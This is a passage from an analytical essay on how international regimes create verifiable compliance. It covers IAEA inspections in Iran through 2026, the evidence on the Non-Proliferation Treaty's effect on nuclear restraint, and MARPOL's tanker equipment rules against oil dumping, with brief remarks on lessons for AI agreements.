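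In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan. Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60 per cent in those tunnels, so the agency asked to check what was there. Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped until the agency returned to the Bushehr power station at the start of June. Later that month the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Grossi expected wider inspections to follow, as Reuters reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

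At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency told its members that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the rule that Iran had stopped applying, it should have given the agency the plant's design long before the war.

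At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* adds that Bushehr was the only place the agency had inspected in the previous quarter, and that talks on a settlement were deadlocked.

### Detection and enforcement

One can read this record as a failure of safeguards. The agency is supposed to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had gone 17 months without checking Iran's. Satellite images can show a truck at the tunnel entrance but not its cargo, so the agency cannot tell its members whether the uranium is still inside.

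Another reading is that the inspectors did their job and others failed to act on their findings. Governments knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had because inspectors had measured nearly all of it. The Board found Iran in breach before the first strike. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board reports such a breach to the Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions or authorise force.

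The second reading fits North Korea well, and Iran up to June 2025. It doesn't fit Iraq before 1991, where the agency detected almost nothing. Even for Iran, it understates the regime's responsibility, because the Board is part of the regime and took six years to make a finding of non-compliance after the questions of 2019. Inspectors can report promptly and still have little effect if the governments on the Board act slowly.

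Carlson and colleagues argue that a high chance of detection also deters cheating. The cases of North Korea and Iran suggest that this is true only if governments expect serious enough consequences. They also show that better instruments cannot make a determined government admit inspectors. Inspection may still have deterred other states, but researchers cannot easily count those that never started a weapons programme because they feared discovery.

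The strikes have also made inspection look riskier to the state being inspected. Iran argues that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. The argument suits a government that was already withholding answers, and it does not release Iran from its obligations, but other states could reasonably share this worry. The agency's members resolved in 1985 and 1990 that attacks on peaceful nuclear plants violate the UN Charter, but they gave the agency no means of preventing them.

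## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a bargain and a norm

Most governments that could build a nuclear weapon have never seriously tried, so inspectors in most countries have had no weapons program to detect. Few experts in the early 1960s expected this. In March 1963 US President John F. Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Four countries had it then, and nine have it now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

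Kennedy was relying on a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, according to an article by Carl Robichaud in Asterisk. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973, and thought many more could follow as costs fell. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel secretly built one in 1967. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs, which it later dismantled. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. McNamara was right about half of his list, though two of those countries got the bomb after 1973, and the wider spread he thought possible did not happen.

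A change in behaviour is better evidence that something prevented proliferation than a failed forecast is, because the forecasters may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make nuclear weapons had done so, but he was generalising from three countries. *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies proliferation, reports that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did so afterwards. The NPT is one of several possible causes of that decline.

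### What each side promised

Under the treaty, the states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. All other parties promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept IAEA inspection. In return, they would have access to civilian nuclear technology. Also in return, Article VI committed all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

The exchange was unequal because non-nuclear states gave up the bomb immediately and accepted inspections, while Article VI set the nuclear states no deadline and did not subject them to inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, many non-nuclear states called the treaty unfair, and Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

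The offer of technology was also a weaker reason to join than the trade clause in the Montreal Protocol, because suppliers didn't reserve the technology for members. Pakistan never joined, yet Canada supplied fuel for its Karachi reactor. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, points out that the NPT even adds to the number of states able to build a bomb, because it promotes nuclear power. One estimate at the time put that number at about thirty. But a civilian programme also makes a secret weapons programme easier to notice. An article in *International Security*, summarised by the Belfer Center, uses declassified American intelligence and finds that the United States detected weapons programmes sooner in countries with nuclear energy programmes, and was more likely to impose sanctions on them.

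Membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975, but most of the countries of greatest concern had not joined. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out. Robichaud, who looks to the treaty for lessons about AI, compares the treaty in these years to a white picket fence.

### How a promise could change what governments do

A state's interest in the bomb often depends on its neighbour. Suppose two rival governments would both prefer a world in which neither has nuclear weapons, but each fears being the only one without them. The value of each outcome to one of them might look like this:

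| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

If the government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will abstain, abstaining is worth 4*p*, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Abstaining is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will build a bomb, even though it would prefer that neither side had one. If a treaty and its inspectors raise that figure to 80 per cent, it will abstain.

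This kind of reassurance will not stop a government that wants the bomb for its own sake. If being the only one armed were worth 5 instead of 3, building would be the better choice however sure the government was that its rival would not build.

The example implies that one state's cheating should weaken other states' restraint. Kaplow (2014) tested this with data on violations of the nuclear rules and found strong evidence that a regime's record affects later compliance. However, growing danger in a region could produce some of the same pattern by giving several governments there new reasons to want a bomb.

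The treaty may also strengthen opponents of the bomb inside a country. Sagan explains that its negotiations and conferences give some officials in foreign and defence ministries a personal interest in keeping it going. Campaigners get an international network and an argument. Companies that run reactors may also oppose a weapons programme, since they could lose access to foreign fuel and equipment. Article VI has some practical importance in these domestic debates even if the nuclear powers never meant it seriously, because supporters of a bomb can point to every new arsenal or test as proof that great powers still rely on these weapons.

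Sagan's third mechanism is prestige. In the 1960s, a nuclear test brought a country into the "nuclear club". By the 1990s, Sagan argues, governments gained standing by belonging to the NPT, and a nuclear test made a country look irresponsible. This is the most distinctive claim about the treaty because it means the NPT changed what governments wanted, as well as what they could do without being caught or punished.

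### France and Ukraine

Sagan supports the claim by comparing France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, with Ukraine, which gave up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

The usual explanation for the French bomb, that France could not trust the United States to risk its own cities for Paris, does not by itself explain why West Germany, Italy, Sweden and others did not build one. They faced a Soviet threat at least as great. The French government started secret weapons research in December 1954 and moved money to a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956. Many writers treat that crisis as decisive because American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt, but Britain suffered the same humiliation even though it had the bomb.

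Sagan therefore thinks French leaders mainly wanted a symbol of great-power status. Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959, once thanked a strategist for a book on nuclear doctrine and told him the only important question was whether France would remain France.

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its territory and a history of Russian domination. Some prominent scholars urged it to keep the weapons, and public support for keeping them grew from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Yet in November 1994 parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and by June 1996 the weapons were gone.

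We can trace how the treaty affected this decision. In 1990, while still part of the Soviet Union, Ukraine tried to join the NPT to show that it had its own foreign policy. Its declaration of sovereignty that July renounced nuclear weapons, so politicians who later wanted to keep them had to argue for breaking a commitment. Many asked only to keep them temporarily. Ukrainian officials also argued that joining the treaty would do more for the country's reputation than joining the nuclear club, whose most recent candidates were Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

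Western governments also threatened Ukraine with economic isolation and offered it money. Sagan accepts that this pressure was critical but thinks the treaty made it more effective. Governments could agree more easily to punish a country defying a common rule, and Ukraine could present American money as help in keeping a promise rather than as payment for giving up its arsenal.

France and Ukraine differed in more than the date, though. France was building its own weapons, and nobody could buy them or punish it severely. Ukraine badly needed foreign help, and according to War on the Rocks, it received compensation for the nuclear material in the warheads, along with security assurances from the nuclear powers. Its decision to disarm was still far from certain in mid-1993. Farago replies to Sagan that security concerns remained important in Ukraine and in his other cases, and that norms cannot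 replace them as an explanation. Long and Grillot (2000) come closer to Sagan's view, and use leaders' ideas and beliefs to explain why both Ukraine and South Africa disarmed.

Ukraine's case seems to be good evidence that the norm made a settlement easier and cheaper, but much weaker evidence that Ukraine would have disarmed for the sake of its reputation without the money and the threats.

Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) looks at five more countries: Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Rublee distinguishes between leaders who came to believe that their country should not have the bomb, those who went along to avoid disapproval, and those who wanted to resemble states they admired. The motive matters for how long restraint lasts, because a leader who only fears disapproval may reconsider when others stop disapproving. Because all five countries ended up without nuclear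 weapons, these cases can show how a norm might work but not how often it fails.

### Are members less likely to seek the bomb?

Comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look effective even when it has changed no state's behaviour. Suppose that 20 of 100 states will try to build a bomb whether or not they sign, and the other 80 have no interest in one. If 76 of the uninterested states and 4 of the others join, only 4 of the 80 members (5 per cent) will seek the bomb, compared with 16 of the 20 non-members (80 per cent).

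Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts believe something like this happened, and that the NPT is an effect of restraint rather than a cause. Earlier statistical work did not settle the matter. Of 13 studies, six found that members were less likely to proliferate and seven found mixed or insignificant results, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

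Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection in a 2016 article described by CSIS. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, given its other characteristics, and then matched members with very similar non-members. Non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. At those rates, about half of non-members and 11 per cent of members would try within a decade.

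This is a large difference, and the sensitivity tests suggest that a missing factor would need quite a strong effect to reverse it. But the factor most likely to be missing is what a government privately wants, which it has good reason to hide. A cabinet that quietly decides against the bomb and then signs the treaty would look the same in the data as one that the treaty restrained. Historians also disagree about when several secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few programmes that recoding one or two can change a result.

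CSIS weakens the sceptics' case by noting that even if no government that joined the treaty wanted the bomb, a later one might. A new leader who wanted nuclear weapons would inherit the inspectors and could get rid of them only by attracting attention. The treaty could therefore restrain some states later, even if it only recorded their preferences when they joined.

### American protection and American sanctions

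The main rival explanation is that the United States stopped its allies from building the bomb. Bell et al. (2023) list the tools it has used on allies as well as adversaries, including alliances, troops stationed abroad, arms sales and sanctions. Countries that wanted the protection of an American alliance had to forgo nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union made sure its allies in Eastern Europe did the same.

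South Korea and Taiwan both faced dangerous neighbours and had started nuclear weapons programmes. They gave up the programmes because they needed American support and risked losing it if they continued.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the record of sanctions makes this explanation look weaker than it is. Countries under sanctions have usually carried on, but the record leaves out those that the threat of sanctions deterred. Suppose 20 governments are considering a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. Once they believe the threat, those 15 never start. The other five go ahead and continue despite sanctions. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show five failures and no successes, although the threat prevented 15 programmes.

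Congress made the threat credible with legislation in the late 1970s. Miller studied a global sample of countries between 1950 and 2000, using a new list of American sanctions. As expected, sanctions did not halt programmes already under way, but states that depended on the United States were much less inclined to begin one. After the legislation, only isolated and inward-looking regimes sought the bomb. Miller's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, attributes most of the decline in interest in nuclear weapons to American policy.

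The timing fits this theory better than it fits the treaty, which had already existed for several years when new programmes became rare. But the evidence does not cleanly separate the effect of sanctions from that of the norm. Miller says that states dependent on the United States are also likely to be more sensitive to norms it promotes. An isolated dictatorship, for example, has less trade to lose and probably also cares less about being called a pariah.

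### Controls on exports after 1974

Exporters changed their policies at about the same time. India was not a party to the NPT, and its test showed that a poor country outside both Cold War alliances could make a bomb. The CIA soon listed ten other countries with the means and motive to do the same. In 1974 supplier countries issued a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that they would export only under IAEA safeguards. A second group, at first called the London Club and now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, drew up voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Governments then wrote these rules into national law.

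The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but Pakistan and North Korea still built one. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book on American policy, the political scientist Julia Macdonald finds the argument about sanctions convincing. But she notes that the new export controls arrived at the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

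The regime was partly responsible for these controls. The NPT had already established that nuclear exports should come with safeguards, and the trigger list specified which exports required them. But exporters agreed on the details only in response to a nuclear explosion by a non-party, much as governments later accepted tougher inspections in response to the discoveries in Iraq.

### Why Washington and Moscow worked together

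The United States and the Soviet Union designed the treaty together even though they were enemies, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain as collusion. In his contribution to the roundtable, Coe argues that the United States might have liked some of its friends to have the bomb, but the Soviet Union would have responded by arming its own. Suppose each superpower gains 2 when an ally gets the bomb and loses 3 when one of the other's allies does. Each is tempted to arm an ally, but if both do, each ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 each gets if both refuse.

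This is the prisoners' dilemma again, but with two players instead of 190. The superpowers could watch each other, retaliate quickly and restrain their own allies, so cooperation was much easier than it would have been among 190 states. The treaty then applied their arrangement to all the states that joined.

American officials recognised the danger at the time. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for nuclear weapons. A committee under President Lyndon Johnson concluded that the United States could prevent the spread of the bomb only with Soviet help. But President Eisenhower had thought its spread was inevitable, and the committee began by noting that some officials still did. The expectation that countries would go without the bomb was therefore missing even in the government that later did most to enforce it.

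Collusion explains the origin of the NPT well, but not everything that followed. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, when there were no longer two blocs to discipline. By then the United States may have been strong enough to enforce the rules on smaller countries largely alone, but that is a poor explanation for why France and China joined. They gave up nothing by joining, since the treaty let them keep their weapons. Their accession shows that membership had become respectable, but it is little evidence of restraint.

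### Whether the norm did work of its own

Some of the restraint did not depend on the treaty. Argentina and Brazil turned away from nuclear competition in the 1980s, when neither had joined it. Argentina had just lost a war to Britain, a nuclear power, so its security had hardly improved. Sagan credits new civilian governments, whose supporters in banking and exporting wanted open markets and saw little value in expensive military programmes.

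Part of the norm is older than the NPT, and the treaty could build on it. Robichaud connects the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons with the taboo against using them, which grew out of reports from Hiroshima. Latin American countries agreed on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature.

The regime still made having the bomb less prestigious. The French government expected admiration for its bomb in 1960, while Ukrainian politicians in 1993 could not expect much for theirs. A rule accepted by nearly every state also helped other governments judge when to apply pressure. Kaplow (2015) found that the mix of nuclear agreements a state had joined affected how likely other governments were to take costly action if it sought the bomb.

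The norm can be tested separately from coercion where coercion is weak, and it has not done well in those cases. Iraq, Libya and North Korea were all parties to the treaty when they worked secretly on nuclear weapons. All three had relatively little to lose from American displeasure, and the norm did not stop them. These cases may slightly understate the norm's effect, since leaders who held back because of it left no secret programme to discover. But nobody has found a good example of a government that badly wanted the bomb, could have built it without serious punishment, and held back because of the NPT.

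The norm is therefore a condition that the regime created, but only in a limited sense. It was largely absent in 1960 and appeared later, and the treaty could plausibly have produced it, but researchers have not ruled out rival explanations for the restraint that came with it. The norm probably helped mainly by making pressure from powerful states easier to coordinate and accept. Sagan himself says the norm could not have emerged without those states' support.

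### Permanent membership, and one departure

The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 the parties had to decide whether to extend it, and they made it permanent.

The United States wanted this outcome and made a concession to get it. In negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, it had demanded that any state be able to leave the ban after ten years. President Bill Clinton's administration dropped the demand in January 1995, despite objections from the Pentagon, because senior officials had decided that non-nuclear states saw it as incompatible with Article VI and might refuse to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently. Sagan presents this as a case of a powerful state bound by a norm it had helped create.

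It can also be read as ordinary bargaining. Non-nuclear states had something Washington wanted and got a concession for it. Once they agreed to a permanent treaty, they could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Their remaining threat was to leave, which would harm them more than it would harm the nuclear powers. The United States signed the test ban in 1996 but has never ratified it.

A party can legally withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that its supreme national interests require it. North Korea did so in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and CSIS describes it as the only state to have withdrawn. Neighbouring South Korea and Japan could build nuclear weapons and had an obvious reason to want them, but both stayed in the treaty. They also remained under American protection, so their restraint fits the alliance explanation at least as well as it fits the norm.

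Proliferation since then has been slower than most forecasts suggested. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, calculates that a new nuclear power has emerged about every seven years on average, and that none had emerged in more than 15 years.

### Three failed conferences

Every five years or so, the parties meet to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia did the same over references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine.

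The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May after four weeks, again without agreement on a final document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the main obstacle was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that the document criticize Iran. Iran rejected this and complained that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the parties, so no government had to block it openly.

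The United States then tried to save seven paragraphs on improving future reviews by having them adopted separately. Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names Iran as an objector.

A final document would have done little for disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Earlier versions had called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026. The final version called instead for "constructive dialogue" that might help with later talks.

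Observers disagree about how much this matters. Viet called a third failure "disastrous". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the parties' legal obligations remained in force but warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep theirs while disarmament stalled. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat non-proliferation and disarmament as separate obligations, and that this erodes the treaty's authority. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) argues that the treaty depends on governments continuing to invest in it, and so rejects the view that it can work perfectly well without agreed documents. In late November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, still described unresolved divisions over every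 part of the bargain.

Miller is less worried about the disarmament promise. The nuclear powers have neglected it for most of the treaty's history, and he cites research suggesting that American disarmament policy had little effect on whether important countries committed to the regime. The treaty still had 191 parties in May 2026. If non-nuclear states had been trading restraint for disarmament, we would expect many more to have left by now.

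The split among the great powers may be a greater danger than the missing document, if Coe and Vaynman are right about why the treaty began. Chatham House notes that the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their quarrels at the 1985 review conference and helped produce an agreement, even though nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq. In 2026 the nuclear powers still cooperated to weaken their own obligations, but they could not agree on what to say about Iran or North Korea.

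American pressure is also losing some of its force. Miller warns that states are learning to protect their economies from sanctions, and that some no longer trust the United States to keep its side of a deal. They have reasons for that distrust. CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, notes that Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 but remained under crippling sanctions until the United States invaded in 2003. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, and NATO intervened there eight years later. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, despite the assurances Ukraine had received when it disarmed. The United States can still restrain Japan and South Korea because they want its protection. To restrain Iran without war, it has to convince the Iranian government that the pressure would end if Iran complied.

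## Oil pollution from tankers: moving the rule to where compliance could be seen

A tanker in mid-ocean is in some ways harder to inspect than a secret enrichment plant, because the tanker moves. Governments agreed on the first limits on dumping oil at sea in 1954 but failed to enforce them for more than twenty years. In the 1970s they added a rule about the equipment a tanker had to carry, and nearly all owners obeyed it. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell's comparison of the two approaches is some of the best evidence that a regime can make compliance easier to verify by changing what it regulates.

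### Why tankers dumped oil

A tanker that has delivered its cargo needs weight to stay stable on the way back, so the crew pumps in seawater as ballast. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, explains that crews used to put this water in some cargo tanks and wash out others with more seawater. The water mixed with oil clinging to the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port.

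This had caused less concern when tankers carried mostly refined products. According to the National Academies' *Tanker Spills* (1991), people did not regard these lighter products as pollutants because they evaporated quickly. But crude oil can float a long way, kill seabirds and foul beaches.

The oil left in the tanks was about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons a voyage on an average tanker. The world's tankers were dumping a million tons or more a year. Mitchell estimates that this was twice as much as accidents released, though only about a quarter of all the oil entering the sea.

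Captains dumped the oil residue because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Many tankers belonged to independent shipowners who carried oil for other companies. If their crews took the trouble to save the residue, much of the benefit would go to the company that owned the cargo.

### Limits that were nearly impossible to police

The 1954 convention restricted how much oil the discharged water could contain near coasts. Oil companies thought the early rules impossible to comply with and helped design replacements. These later became part of MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, which governments adopted in 1973 and revised in 1978. As Mitchell describes them, the limits worked like this:

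| Limit | Who could detect a breach | Who could prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast or in specially protected areas | Air and naval patrols | The state that detected it |
| At most 60 litres of oil per mile elsewhere | Air and naval patrols | The state where the ship was registered |
| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity on each ballast voyage | Inspectors at the port where the ship next loaded | Either state |

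A tanker with 400 tons of residue would have carried about 100,000 tons of cargo, so the total limit allowed it to discharge less than 7 tons. The limit per mile alone would have allowed it to discharge all 400 tons over roughly 7,500 miles.

If every captain had obeyed the limit on total discharge, it would have ended nearly all of this pollution. The limit on discharge per mile was hard to enforce, because a patrol had to find the ship while it was discharging, and a pilot looking at a slick could hardly tell whether the ship was releasing 50 litres a mile or 100. Only the ship's own state could prosecute a breach of the per-mile limit, and states with large fleets had little interest in regulating them. The total limit was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. But that check depended on oil-exporting states, which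 had little reason to delay a customer over oil dumped thousands of miles away.

Downs and colleagues cite Mitchell's finding that discharges from 1954 to 1978 were three to thirty times the legal limit. Measured against the limit on total discharge, thirty times would be 200 tons for the average tanker, or half the oil left in its tanks.

### Separate tanks and washing with crude oil

MARPOL kept the discharge limits and also required two kinds of equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing equipment sprays some of the cargo onto the tank walls during unloading. The sprayed crude dissolves the oily residue better than water does, and the crew pumps the mixture ashore with the rest of the cargo.

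Large tankers built before 1980 had to have either segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing equipment. Those built from 1980 to 1982 had to have segregated ballast tanks, and those built later had to have both.

Owners installed segregated tanks even though the tanks took up cargo space and made ships more expensive to build. Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, called compliance with the requirement "almost perfect". Unlike the Helsinki sulphur protocol, the rule also made its targets do something they would not otherwise have done.

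### Why owners obeyed the equipment rules

A missing ballast tank is visible in every port the ship visits. Suppose inspectors examine one in ten arriving ships, and a tanker makes 20 port calls a year. Its chance of escaping inspection is about 12 per cent over one year (0.9 to the power of 20) and under 2 per cent over two. A discharge that a patrol misses leaves nothing to find later, so occasional inspections work much better against missing equipment than occasional patrols do against dumping.

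Most violations were prevented before a port inspection could find them. An owner who wanted to leave out the tanks would have needed a shipyard to build an illegal ship and a classification society to certify it. Classification societies are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and survey them during and after construction, and insurers rely on their certificates. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* argues that the equipment rules lowered governments' costs by building on existing arrangements, and prevented violations instead of merely deterring them. In another article, Mitchell (1994) says the regime "coerced compliance", which is a fair description because an owner could find hardly anyone willing to help break the rule.

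Governments still use these private inspectors. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Rules for the Protection of the Marine Environment Relating to Tank Vessels* (2025) include a section on authorising classification societies. The weakness is that the shipowner pays the society and may be able to take the ship to a competitor. Fear of being sued, however, gives the society a reason to be strict. In The Motorship's *Double trouble*, the president of one large society, ABS, complained that after a tanker accident the society was more likely than the operator to end up in court. A society probably has less to fear from overlooking problems with equipment that prevents routine pollution, because there may be no accident to investigate, but it would find it difficult to explain a whole set of missing tanks as an oversight.

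Port states also gained penalties that owners took seriously. They could detain a ship until it no longer threatened the marine environment, and they could turn away a tanker without a pollution prevention certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Detention did not make a ship legal, so it could be detained or turned away again at the next port. An owner who saved $5 million by leaving out the tanks could have paid for 250 days in detention, but still risked having a tanker that could not do business.

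Scholars who think states need help and information more than punishment have used the tanker rules as a model case. Downs and colleagues object that greater transparency came with much stronger sanctions. They are right that the case doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. MARPOL both made violations easier to see and strengthened the sanctions for them, so Mitchell's comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The changes probably depended on each other, since detention is useful only if an inspector can find the violation while the ship is in port.

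### Could the market explain it?

Owners might have bought the equipment because it paid for itself. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and crude oil washing saves oil that would otherwise go overboard.

Mitchell addresses this by comparing two rules within the same regime. Both applied to the same countries over the same years, and tanker owners had strong economic reasons to violate both. Higher oil prices or growing public concern about pollution should therefore have improved compliance with the discharge limits too. Owners obeyed the other rule far better, which suggests that the rules themselves made the difference.

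Segregated ballast tanks are particularly good evidence because they brought the owner no economic benefit, yet cost $5 million a ship and added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Higher oil prices could explain why an owner bought washing equipment, but not why the same owner also paid for these tanks.

This is a stronger test than most of the evidence on the Montreal Protocol or the NPT, where members differed from non-members in many ways. But it measures what owners installed, not how much oil stayed out of the sea. That difference is small for segregated tanks, because a crew that fills them with clean seawater has no oily ballast to dump. Crude oil washing depends more on the crew, who have to use the equipment properly on each voyage.

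### The price, and American pressure

Shipping states had a reasonable argument against the equipment rules. Mitchell calculates that careful operation without new tanks could save $17,000 worth of oil a voyage, or $3.4 million if a tanker makes 200 voyages in its lifetime. Segregated tanks cost $5.3 million, which makes them $8.7 million a ship more expensive, for roughly the same protection if captains operate carefully. Governments were paying that difference, or making shipowners pay it, to get a rule they could verify.

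Most shipping states would not have chosen this without pressure from the United States, which had proposed double hulls. These put a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea and cost even more than segregated tanks. Mitchell says governments accepted the cheaper equipment largely to avoid double hulls.

*Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership had passed from Britain, whose concern about the problem and influence were both moderate, to the United States. The United States cared much more, had much more power over other states, and could learn from over fifteen years of failed policies. Its power came partly from its ports. In the mid-1970s the U.S. Coast Guard prepared rules based on the 1973 convention that would also cover foreign tankers carrying oil to or from the United States. An owner could ignore them only by giving up that trade, and a ship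 barred from American ports would also sell for less.

The American threat explains why governments adopted the equipment rules, but it does not by itself explain the difference in compliance. If the United States had pressed just as hard for lower discharges, it would still have been unable to see what tankers discharged.

The rules have lasted. The U.S. Code requires new crude tankers of 20,000 tons or more to have segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing. Barbados' *Merchant Shipping Oil Pollution Prevention Regulations 2025* also cover ballast tanks on new tankers of that size.

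Double hulls came later, after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The Motorship reported an estimate that 461 old single-hulled tankers without segregated ballast would leave service by 2005. The phase-out seems to have gone fairly well. Erik Ranheim of Intertanko, a tanker owners' association, had heard of no failures to apply it, according to Marine Link. But almost 200 smaller tankers that should have left service before 2005 were still in the records. Some may have been carrying other cargoes or sailing only within one country. Port inspection is less useful for policing ships that rarely visit foreign ports.

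### Dumping continued

Ships also produce oily waste in their engine rooms, which separate ballast tanks don't prevent. Between February and August 2022, crew on the tanker *Swift Winchester* used a hose to send this waste through the sewage tank and into the sea, bypassing the required equipment. They left the discharges out of the ship's oil record book. Schuler (2025), in *V.Ships Norway Fined $2 Million for Illegal Oil Discharges from Tanker*, reports that a junior member of the engine crew told the company's superintendent about the discharges.

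Cargo ships have the same problem. Marine Link reported that the company that ran the bulk carrier *Pac Antares* received a $12 million fine after admitting, among other offences, that the crew had failed to record oily discharges in 2019. Prosecutions show that a ship can have all the right equipment and still pollute, but they can't show how common dumping is, since they count only the crews who were caught.

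The parties to MARPOL have responded partly by adding requirements for ships' equipment. One amendment, reproduced by the US Marine Mammal Commission, requires a device that automatically stops the discharge when the water contains more than 15 parts per million of oil. The *Amendments to Annex I of MARPOL 73/78* prohibit piping that leads directly overboard from an oily sludge tank, except through the standard discharge connection. Inspectors can check the pipes in port, but a crew can still attach a hose at sea and remove it before arrival.

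Insurers have therefore looked for ways to make tampering visible too. In 2009 the Standard Club, which insures ships, advised owners to lock and tag discharge valves and monitor waste with tamper-proof "white boxes". It also suggested that deck officers check the engine crew's measurements of the waste tanks and that staff ashore compare them with disposal records. These cross-checks are close to the IAEA's material accountancy for plutonium.

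Governments still need penalties for the pollution itself. If they punished ships only for missing equipment, crews would have no reason to use the equipment on board. *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, a study of how the Coast Guard prevents oil spills, concludes that, in theory, the best scheme combines penalties for the amount spilled with penalties for violations that inspectors find before a spill.

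### Choosing what to regulate

MARPOL's negotiators regulated something that was visible by day and closely tied to oil pollution, so they did not need a way to see oil leaving a ship at night. The IAEA similarly counts nuclear material instead of trying to judge a government's intentions, and an AI agreement might count chips.

Regulating a visible feature, such as a ship's equipment, works only if that feature controls the harmful activity. Segregated tanks do this unusually well because they remove the need to put ballast water in oily tanks. A filter does it less well because a crew can bypass it. The regulated object must also pass through places where someone can inspect and stop it. Tankers are large and expensive, and they have to enter ports to earn money. If thousands of small boats had been dumping the oil, an equipment rule might have been no easier to enforce than a discharge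 limit. Mitchell warns in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that researchers who compare treaties must account for such differences between problems.

The ports, the classification societies and American power over shipping existed independently of the regime. The regime did create the ability to verify compliance, which had been missing since 1954, by adding a rule whose violations port officials and surveyors could see. This required no breakthrough in surveillance, but governments had to accept a rule that cost more than the one it supplemented.

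## Regimes that did not create what they needed

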